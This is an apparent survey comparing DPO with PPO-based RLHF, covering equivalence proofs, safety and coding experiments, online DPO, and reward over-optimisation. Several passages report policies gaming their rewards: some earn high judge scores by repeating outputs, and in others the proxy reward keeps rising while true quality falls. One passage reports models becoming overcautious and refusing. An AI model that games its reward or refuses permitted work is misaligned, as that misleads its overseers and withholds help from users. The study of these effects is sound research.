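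The first half follows from DPO's derivation. Suppose a reward model minimises the loss on the preference pairs, and PPO finds the exact optimal policy for it. The differences between that policy's implicit rewards equal the differences between the reward model's scores. Since both losses depend only on these differences, the policy also minimises the DPO loss. So if PPO can exploit an error in the reward model, DPO can arrive at the same bad policy.

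An extreme case of the coverage problem, with three responses, proves the second half. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each and never produces y₃. The dataset holds a single pair, in which y₁ beat y₂. If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is

log(1 + (b/a)^β)

This is lowest when b = 0, whatever the value of a, so the loss does not determine how the policy divides the remaining probability between y₁ and y₃:

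| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

PPO can't give y₃ any probability, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

The proof assumes that both methods reach exact optima, and the counterexample only works if the reference probability is zero. Real language models give every response a nonzero probability, so PPO's protection depends on whether β is large enough to offset the reward model's errors.

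The theorem also doesn't establish which of the many minimisers DPO will find. Training starts at the reference model and stops after a few passes through the data, so it may never get close to the 0.9 policy. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was missing from the preference data. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from moving towards them.

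### Safety training of Llama 2

For a realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then trained it on SafeRLHF, which has over 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They counted the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Evaluation models that played no part in training scored the results. Helpfulness is relative to Beaver, a model released by the dataset's creators:

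| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after extra SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

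When both methods started from the same Alpaca model, PPO's safety rate was 44 points higher than DPO's. Most of that gap came from a poor match between DPO's starting model and its data. Extra SFT closed 16 points of the gap, and filtering the preference pairs closed another 24. When both responses in a pair are unsafe, DPO still trains the policy towards the preferred one.

Filtering out pairs of two safe responses sharply lowered DPO's helpfulness score, because the policy had learned from those pairs which safe answers were more helpful. PPO's model also became overcautious without them and often refused to answer. But PPO hadn't needed the filtering, because its safety rate stayed above 92% with every version of the data.

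On 100 prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4 rated PPO's response better on 42, DPO's better on 30 and the rest as ties. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### Programming problems

The largest gap between PPO and DPO was on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Each version of Code Llama 34B wrote 1,000 programs per problem. The researchers ran these on the public tests and submitted ten per problem to the hidden tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, the PPO model 22.4% and the DPO model none.

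The DPO model was trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. After one pass over the data, it produced meaningless fragments of code and scored zero. An iterative version, trained mainly on the policy's own programs, solved 3.2% of the problems. The zero score shows that DPO can fail badly on such data, but it is a poor measure of what the method can achieve because the run collapsed.

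These experiments also favoured PPO in ways that ordinary preference training would not. PPO's reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, so there were no errors from a reward model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. PPO also kept generating new programs over 16 passes through the problems, while ordinary DPO learned from a fixed set. The iterative DPO runs partly address this objection, since they also used new samples and true test results.

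Tuning was also uneven. For DPO, the researchers fixed β and the learning rate and varied the batch size. For PPO, they added three techniques and chose the best checkpoint on validation data. Even so, PPO did not always improve on SFT. The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 29.4% of introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, with PPO and 30.0% with SFT.

The starting model affected DPO far more than PPO here too. When Code Llama 13B had SFT before training on APPS, DPO's average score was 12.8% and PPO's was 15.1%. Without SFT, DPO scored 0.24% and PPO 13.8%.

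### How much PPO depends on its settings

The same study shows how easily a comparison could have gone the other way. The table adds PPO's three techniques one at a time. The dialogue column gives the average score from a separate reward model, for Llama 2 7B. The APPS columns give the share of problems that Code Llama 34B solved within five attempts:

| Training | Dialogue | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
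|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Baseline PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With large batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Baseline PPO more than halved the SFT model's score on introductory programming problems. Without further tests, this result would have suggested that reinforcement learning damages programming ability. In dialogue, by contrast, baseline PPO was already close to PPO's best result.

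Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If 5% of programs pass and get a reward of 10, the rest get 0, and the value model predicts the average of 0.5, then the raw advantages are 9.5 for a pass and −0.5 for a failure. Normalisation turns them into 4.4 and −0.23. The size of an update then depends less on the scale of the rewards, which matters when rewards are large but rare.

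Large batches help for a related reason. At a 5% pass rate, a batch of 64 programs contains about three successes, and the update depends heavily on which three. The researchers' default batch of 512 contains about 26, so the update depends less on any one of them.

The last technique lets the reference model follow the policy. As training proceeds, the software moves the reference model's parameters a little towards the policy's:

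θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ_policy

where η is slightly below 1. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy moves, but no longer ties it firmly to the SFT model. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference holds the policy too close to its starting point for hard tasks.

In the example with responses A, B and C, the optimal probability of C is 0.53 with β = 1 and a fixed reference. If the developer made that optimal policy the new reference and trained again, C's probability would rise to 0.80, then to 0.93 after a third round. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so k rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty of β/k. Updating the reference with a moving average is more gradual, but it weakens the original penalty in the same way.

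This raised the score by only 0.002 in dialogue. Like dropping the penalty altogether, it is safer when rewards come from true test results than when they come from a learned reward model.

PPO was also more sensitive to β than DPO. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's dialogue score from 0.718 to 0.629 and DPO's from 0.611 to 0.597.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) measures how much PPO and DPO vary between runs by training Llama 3.1 8B with three random seeds and comparing the resulting changes in the model's parameters. The changes from training for helpfulness had an average similarity of 0.998 across DPO runs and 0.925 across PPO runs, where 1 means the same direction. Some difference is inevitable because PPO samples different responses in each run, and two models with different parameters can still perform equally well. But a single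 PPO run is weaker evidence about PPO than a single DPO run is about DPO.

### Five datasets and a learned reward model

The Tülu 2.5 project, also from 2024, avoids one of the main objections to the programming tests. It trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with PPO and DPO on each of five preference datasets, with PPO using a reward model learned from preferences. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across the datasets and benchmarks. It led by 2.9 points in coding and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness.

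PPO's coding advantage therefore doesn't depend entirely on access to true rewards. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because PPO generated new responses during training and DPO did not. Given the drop in truthfulness, a developer could reasonably choose either method, depending on the model's purpose.

The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The researchers compared 14 preference datasets and got the best results from varied synthetic data with separate ratings for different aspects of each response. Accurate judgements of which response was better mattered more than the quality of the responses.

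Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post from the project's team, reports that switching to PPO on the same data added 1.2 points. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model for the 13-billion-parameter policy then improved some benchmarks but not others. The PPO models were also, in the post's words, "extremely yappy and a little unhinged", despite high scores on a chat benchmark that corrects for length.

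Later work also finds that data matters, but findings differ on which part of it matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the preferred responses is the main influence on DPO's results. Pairs with a wide contrast between the two responses also help, but the paper attributes much of this benefit to their preferred responses usually being better. Better preferred responses can't be the whole explanation, because Olmo 3's developers improved their results by choosing worse rejected responses.

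### Comparisons from 2025 and late 2024

PPO's small lead did not reappear when Lambert and colleagues compared the methods for Tülu 3 in late 2024. In their early tests on UltraFeedback, two PPO runs averaged 54.5 and 55.5, and ordinary DPO averaged 55.2. All three scored slightly below the SFT model they started from.

In a second comparison, the researchers trained a reward model on one of their own preference mixtures and ran PPO on the same prompts as DPO. PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about four hours on one, so PPO used roughly 14 times as many machine-hours. The researchers did not tune the reward model, and they note that more work might have raised PPO's score.

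*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) addresses uneven tuning by giving 17 algorithms the same tuning budget, trying three values for each of three settings. The researchers, mostly at Google, made over 3,500 training runs with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. DPO finished in the leading group with GRPO, REINFORCE with a baseline and two other methods, but PPO did not.

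Their DPO was an online version that collected new preferences during training, so it had access to fresh responses, as PPO does. That access may partly explain PPO's lead in the 2024 studies. But the test has its own weaknesses. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, was right only about 70% of the time, and some policies earned high rewards by repeating the same output. An equal budget may also disadvantage PPO if it needs more tuning than simpler methods.

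### Results that change with model size

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, held the software, model family and training problems fixed across about 240 runs. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K problems. Li's comparison of methods included no PPO runs, but it did include SGRPO and GSPO, two variants of GRPO. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes:

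| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not run |
| GSPO | 19.9% | 39.6% | Not run |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO scored 8.9 points higher than DPO, but GSPO scored 9.5 points lower, so generating new answers during training did not guarantee a better result. SimPO ranked last among the preference methods at that size but first at 7 billion parameters. The experiment had no reinforcement learning runs at 7 billion, so it doesn't show whether SGRPO would have kept its lead.

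The differences were also small on MATH, which was not in the training data. When Li tested five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on it, their scores were within 0.54 points of each other. Part of the gap on GSM8K came from formatting. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter model gave correct answers 62.9% of the time, but only 10.7% of its answers were both correct and in the required format.

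Li also trained 20 versions of DPO, with five seeds each, at 1.5 billion parameters. None was significantly better than the original after a correction for the number of comparisons.

### When each method should win

The results may conflict because the better method depends on whether the reward model or the policy is too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses what each method would achieve with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the optimal policy, RLHF and DPO do equally well. If only the policy is too limited, as in the earlier example of a policy with a single parameter, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage. If both are too limited, either method can do better.

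They tested these predictions with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, using an online version of DPO. RLHF did better than DPO when they weakened the policy by freezing half its layers. When they instead weakened the reward model by training only its last layers, DPO did better.

Shi and colleagues expect RLHF to have a further advantage when data are limited. A reward model only has to score complete responses, while a DPO policy has to express the same preferences through the probability of each token, which also depends on what is likely to follow. In a two-token task where only k of d features affect the first token's reward, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of preference pairs, whereas DPO's shrinks in proportion to d / n. With 1,000 features, 50 of them relevant, those quantities are 345 / n and 1,000 / n, ignoring constant factors.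 In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, separate reward models also learned preferences more accurately than DPO, especially when data were scarce.

This account fits the programming results of Xu and colleagues, where PPO had a perfect reward. It is less convincing for the sentiment experiment in the original DPO paper. Shi and colleagues think PPO did worse than DPO there because of a weak reward model, but PPO also did worse when it used the true reward.

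## Fixed and freshly sampled data: DPO from offline to online

PPO's lead over DPO in the 2024 comparisons could come from reinforcement learning itself or from training on new responses from the current policy. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so running it on fresh ones separates the two explanations.

DPO's loss needs only two responses and a preference label, which can come from any source. In online DPO, the current policy generates several responses to a prompt. A reward model, judge model or verifier scores them, and a high-scoring response is paired with a low-scoring one. The policy takes a DPO step on a batch of these pairs and then generates new responses. Semi-online DPO works the same way, except that the responses come from a copy of the policy that is updated only every few steps. In iterative DPO, the copy is updated only after a full pass through the data.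 This is slow enough for people to supply the labels, as in Llama 3's rounds of training on recent human preferences, whereas the faster versions need an automatic scorer.

### How often to refresh the samples

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested this whole range at Meta, starting every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained separate models for mathematics and for chat. In mathematics, a verifier checked the final answers, and each pair combined a random correct response with a random wrong one. In chat, an open 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed the pair. The researchers also ran GRPO, which uses the same kind of scores without forming pairs.

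The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of math problems, and results on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (judged by GPT-4 Turbo) and Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4o).

| Training | Sampling model refreshed | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Unstable | Unstable |
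| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | Not run | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

On Math500, every run with refreshed samples beat offline DPO by 3.5 to 5.2 points. The differences among those runs are too small to rank them, so training on answers from a model up to 100 steps out of date did no measurable harm. Long gaps between refreshes were a bigger problem for chat. Those runs used only 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so 100 steps would have meant about three passes through the prompts without a refresh.

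GRPO and online DPO each scored highest on one of the chat benchmarks, and both were far ahead of offline DPO. Most of the advantage over offline DPO therefore doesn't depend on a reinforcement learning loss. Neither pairing every correct answer with every wrong one nor adding GRPO's loss to DPO's made a substantial difference.

The offline run in this experiment is stronger than ordinary offline DPO because it used the starting model's own responses, whereas many preference datasets contain other models' responses. This makes the comparison cleaner, as does using the same loss and scorer for all the DPO runs. In mathematics, however, the online and semi-online runs also refreshed the reference model, while the offline run did not. A moving reference gives the policy more freedom, which may explain part of the gap in mathematics but not the gap in chat, where all the runs kept the reference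 model fixed.

Without that moving reference, online DPO's responses in the mathematics runs could become extremely short, and the reward on validation problems fell. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw DPO runs diverge suddenly, which they reduced by changing a setting of the Adam optimiser. They tested only one starting model, so other models may need different refresh rates.

Training on fresh samples also improves only what the scorer measures. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and mathematics prompts, with the reward model scoring chat and the verifier scoring mathematics, gave 57.3% on Math500 and raised the Arena-Hard score to 57.1.

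### The models that online DPO needs

Online DPO gives up two of the savings that made DPO attractive, because the policy has to generate text during training and something has to score it. The value model doesn't return, because a baseline would still cancel between the two responses in a pair. By the earlier memory rule, with every model at 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

| Model | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO with a KL penalty | PPO |
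|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 112 GB | 112 GB | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Value model | None | None | None | 112 GB |
| Reference model | 14 GB | 14 GB | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Reward model | None | 14 GB | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Total | 126 GB | 140 GB | 140 GB | 252 GB |

Online DPO needs 126 GB if it uses a verifier instead of a reward model, the same as offline DPO. The developer can no longer compute the reference probabilities in advance, because the responses don't exist yet. Many systems also keep a second copy of the policy's weights for generating text, which adds 14 GB to any of the three online methods. In most of Meta's runs, this copy used 8 GPUs and training used another 32.

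Online DPO and GRPO need the same models but differ in how much of the generated text they train on. GRPO trains on the whole group of responses, which was eight in Meta's main runs, while online DPO scores a group but trains on only two. Training on fewer responses saves memory in the training step, though not in generation.

Semi-online DPO also saves time. Between refreshes, the sampling model can generate all the responses for the coming steps in parallel, without waiting for the policy to update. Longer intervals save more time, and the savings matter most for large models, which generate text slowly.

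If the scorer is a reward model trained on human preferences, online DPO also needs RLHF's first stage. It then follows RLHF's two-stage pipeline, with DPO's loss in place of PPO.

### Why RLHF and DPO might be expected to tie

Meta's scorers supplied new information with every new response. For example, the verifier could check any new solution against the correct answer. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns from the same preference pairs that DPO would use, so its scores for new responses are only predictions based on old labels. It is less obvious why training on those predictions should help.

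*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) frames the puzzle using the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory. It implies that nothing computed from preference labels can contain more information about people's preferences than the labels do. Fitting a reward model can lose some of that information, and sampling from the policy can't add any.

They also prove that two-stage RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model can express the same set of reward functions as the policy, whose implicit rewards are log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) when β = 1. Both methods must also reach their exact optimum, and the policy must be able to represent DPO's optimum.

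The proof has two steps. First, the reward model and DPO minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss on the same pairs, one with its score and the other with its implicit reward. Minimising the same loss over the same set of functions gives the same answer, so the fitted reward is

r̂(x, y) = log(π_DPO(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Second, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty turns a reward into the policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)). Substituting the fitted reward gives

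π_ref(y|x) × π_DPO(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = π_DPO(y|x)

so the second stage of RLHF returns the policy that DPO had already found.

In the example with responses A, B and C, a reward model limited to the same functions would learn DPO's implicit rewards of −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. The second stage would then convert these rewards back into DPO's probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

The theorem holds even when data is scarce or unrepresentative. If a small dataset happened to overrate A, both methods would overrate A by the same amount. When several policies minimise the loss, both methods have the same set of optima.

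Developers often build the reward model from the same SFT model as the policy, so the main condition can look nearly true in practice. If it were true, generating text during RLHF would waste computation.

### Summaries with a single optimiser

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the tie occurs in practice. They trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using OpenAI's human comparisons. They used DPO with the same settings for every policy to avoid comparing optimisers. Offline DPO trained directly on the human comparisons. For online DPO, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair.

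With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and this gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the data. Both methods took the same number of gradient steps from the same starting point. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

"Online" has a looser meaning here than in Meta's experiment. Swamy and colleagues sampled all the summaries in one batch before training. When that batch came from the SFT model, the procedure was much the same as what Lanchantin and colleagues call offline. The two experiments therefore measure different changes, each of which brought a clear gain. Swamy and colleagues switched DPO from human-labelled responses by various models to responses from its own starting model, labelled by a reward model. Lanchantin and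 colleagues switched it from one batch of its starting model's responses to batches from newer versions of the policy.

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap they found. One is that a policy learns more from responses it is likely to write. They object that this doesn't explain how such responses help when their labels are only a reward model's estimates.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model. This may contribute, but offline and online DPO used the same form of regularisation in these tests and the gap remained. SimPO also does well without a reference model.

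Extra pairs might also make optimisation easier even if they contain no new information, much as a Sudoku is easier with extra squares filled in. In a test of this idea, adding posts from the SFT dataset nearly tripled the number of pairs for online DPO but barely improved the win rate.

They also tested whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, by replacing the human comparisons with pairs of summaries from the SFT model alone, labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO still improved the policy that had been through offline DPO, but when it started from the SFT model, it did only about as well as offline DPO. The researchers consider the second result unsurprising, because online DPO was then relabelling the same model's summaries with a less reliable judge. The result also suggests that much of the original gap came from the mismatch between the human-labelled summaries and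 the policy's own.

The last possibility is that reward models generalise better than policies. The evidence supports this, since separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards and were better at picking the best of many new summaries. Swamy and colleagues treat this as still needing an explanation, because both kinds of model start from the same network and learn from the same data.

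### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

One explanation for why two-stage training can outperform offline DPO is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn a good reward model from fewer examples than it would need to learn a good policy. Reinforcement learning, or online DPO, then turns this simple reward model into a policy. In effect, two-stage training searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches among all policies. With limited data, the smaller search is less likely to end at a bad policy that happens to fit the labels.

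This is consistent with the theorem, under which the two methods share an optimum when they search the same functions. Neural networks tend to find simple functions first, so a reward model and a policy may in practice search different functions even if they have the same architecture.

Experiments with reward models of different sizes suggest that judging summaries is simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement.

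If the explanation is right, the gap should disappear on tasks where writing is no harder than judging. The researchers built two such tasks. In the first, the model had to summarise each post in two words, so writing involved almost no planning. Online DPO improved the offline policy's win rate by at most about one point.

In the second experiment, ROUGE-L replaced the judge. This metric measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. Computing it requires the reference summary, and a model with access to that summary could copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement. The policy had not reached its limit, since another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

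The explanation predicts both results, but they could have other causes. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict overlap with a summary it wasn't given, and a poor reward model would also have made online DPO useless. The pairs in that test also came from the SFT model, so offline DPO was already training on well-matched responses.

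The explanation also implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, because the labels alone would then be enough to determine the best policy. The experiments could not test this. The gap stayed constant at 10 to 12 points, but Swamy and colleagues reply that even the full set of about 93,000 comparisons is probably far too small to show the effect.

### Rival explanations

Four other accounts of offline DPO's weakness lead to different predictions about what would help:

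| Account | Cause of the gap | What should narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues | A good policy takes more data to learn than a good reward model | Tasks where writing is as easy as judging, or far more data |
| Song and colleagues | The fixed pairs don't constrain responses outside the data | Measuring the KL penalty on fresh samples, even without labels |
| Shi and colleagues | The policy is less able than the reward model to express the true preferences | A more capable policy |
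| Gopalan and colleagues | The mix of pairs determines which errors a limited policy makes | A better mix of pairs, or a corrected loss |
| Razin and colleagues | The implicit reward depends too heavily on exact wording | A separate reward model |

Song and colleagues tested their prediction about coverage with an algorithm called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the ordinary DPO loss on fixed pairs. It also samples new responses from the policy, uses them only to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, and penalises that divergence directly. No one labels or scores the new responses, so HyPO needs the same two models as offline DPO, but it takes extra time to generate text.

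On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. Divergence from the reference model fell from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger one. Fresh samples can thus help without any new labels. But HyPO's win rate was below PPO's in similar tests, so coverage probably explains only part of the gap.

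The coverage argument appears to conflict with the equivalence theorem, which holds for any data, because the two make different assumptions about the reward model. In the earlier example, a fourth response, D, had a reference probability of one in a million and appeared in no pair, yet a policy that gave it a probability of 0.9 could minimise the DPO loss. With β = 1, that policy's implicit reward for D is about 15 higher than for C, the best response in the data. If a reward model can express the same functions as the policy, it can overrate D by the same amount, and reinforcement learning would then produce the same bad policy.

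Song and colleagues assume instead that the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, which developers can enforce by clipping them. They prove that the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then at most 2R/β. With R = 2 and β = 1, the divergence can be at most 4, while the bad policy's is about 12. Implicit rewards are not bounded in this way, so RLHF's advantage here comes from the bounded scores as well as the fresh samples.

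According to Shi and colleagues, whether online DPO can match RLHF depends on which model is too limited. They construct a case where the reward model can express the true reward but the policy can't express the optimal policy. In that case, online DPO does no better than offline DPO, and both do worse than RLHF. If the reward model and the policy can express the same functions, but these include neither the true reward nor the optimal policy, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and in some cases online DPO outperforms both. Online DPO can do better because its pairs come from the current policy, so it fits the reward most closely on responses the policy gives. The reward model in standard RLHF is fitted to a fixed set of responses and doesn't adjust as the policy changes.

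Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well in Meta's experiment, but these theoretical results don't rule out tasks on which one would clearly beat the other.

**Misspecification.** A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the truth. In the earlier example from Gopalan and colleagues, where the policy has one parameter, DPO lowered the average reward from 2.00 to 1.94 because nearly all the pairs compared the middling response with the worst. If nearly all the pairs compare the best response with the middling one, DPO raises the average to 2.03.

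Sampling pairs from the starting policy would also fix this example. That policy gives each response a probability of one third, so the pairs would contain all three comparisons equally often. DPO trained on those pairs with accurate labels would again reach 2.03, compared with 2.04 for RLHF with the true reward. Fresh samples can therefore help by changing the mix of comparisons, even when the fixed data already include every response.

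The same example helps explain a disagreement about whether global coverage is enough for DPO to come close to the optimal policy. Song and colleagues prove that it is, while Gopalan and colleagues argue that it isn't. In the example, the reference model covers every response well, and DPO still goes wrong. Both proofs can be right, because the first also assumes that DPO's implicit reward is accurate on typical responses from the reference model. The one-parameter policy can't meet that condition, and good coverage doesn't help it do so, because coverage only limits the harm from errors in the implicit reward that are already small.

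Razin and colleagues' results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that judging is easier to learn than writing. In their route-finding experiment, a policy judged answers accurately but could not produce a correct one. They also prove that the implicit reward can score every correct response above every wrong one by a margin of δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 2 and β = 1, that factor is 7.4, so the chance of a correct answer could go from one in a billion to about seven in a billion.

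A weaker version of the idea holds despite this objection. The policy's token probabilities have to reflect what is likely to follow, even though the policy doesn't need to become good at writing first. Shi and colleagues give this as a reason why DPO can need more data than training a reward model does.

If the problem lies in DPO's loss, a better loss should help without any new samples. Gopalan and colleagues propose one called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data:

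−log σ(r̂(x, preferred) + δ_preferred − r̂(x, rejected) − δ_rejected)

Here r̂ is the implicit reward, and the δ terms account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. Without a restriction, the δ terms could fit all the labels by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. A second term in the loss therefore penalises any combination of δ terms that would have changed the policy under RLHF. The justification assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model.

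Before training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Training on the same fixed pairs raised the score to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. This suggests that part of offline DPO's weakness comes from its loss rather than its data. The test did not include RLHF or online DPO, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between those methods and offline DPO AuxDPO would close.

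## Over-optimisation and falling likelihoods

Liu and colleagues' survey of DPO lists more stable training among its advantages over RLHF, and PPO does depend more heavily on its settings. But stable training can still produce a worse model, because DPO's loss measures how well the policy fits the preference pairs, and a better fit doesn't guarantee better responses.

### A proxy reward and a gold one

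To measure over-optimisation, researchers have to track true quality throughout training, which would take a very large number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They treated its scores as true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO, usually without a KL penalty, and recorded the policy's proxy and gold scores.

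The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The gain in gold score closely followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at log d = a/b. The policy therefore loses its whole gain once the divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, chosen for illustration, the gain peaks at 1.48 when the divergence is 55 and disappears when it is 403.

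Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. However, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of dataset size, so a developer can't use their curve to decide how far to train on a given set of labels.

Random errors in the proxy alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Only half of any gain in the proxy score is then real, but the gold score still rises with it. For the gold score to fall, the errors must behave differently, for example by growing as responses become less like the proxy's training data.

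A KL penalty did not help much. It made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run sooner would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on PPO's settings. They also found that best-of-N sampling both improved and damaged the gold score at far lower KL divergence than PPO did. Two methods can therefore reach the same KL divergence with different amounts of optimisation, which makes it hard to compare PPO and DPO by this measure.

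### The same rise and fall without a reward model

DPO has no proxy score to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that its results also peak and then decline. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using seven values of β and three losses. With Δ as the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, the losses are:

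| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(Δ) |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − Δ) |
| IPO | (Δ − 1)² |

Instead of a gold score, they used the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's. For all three losses, this win rate rose with divergence from the reference model and then fell. When β was small, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The policy had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated data can't have caused the decline.

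With DPO, the 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model deteriorated less. In the PPO experiments, a 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. A likely reason is that a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so a small policy means a small reward model.

Gao and colleagues' earlier curve also fitted the DPO results, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well, so the results support a rise and fall but not one particular formula. The study had no PPO runs, so it can't show whether DPO or PPO deteriorates faster.

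A developer can't detect the decline from DPO's usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was a useful predictor of the win rate. The only reliable way to decide when to stop training is to generate responses and evaluate them. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

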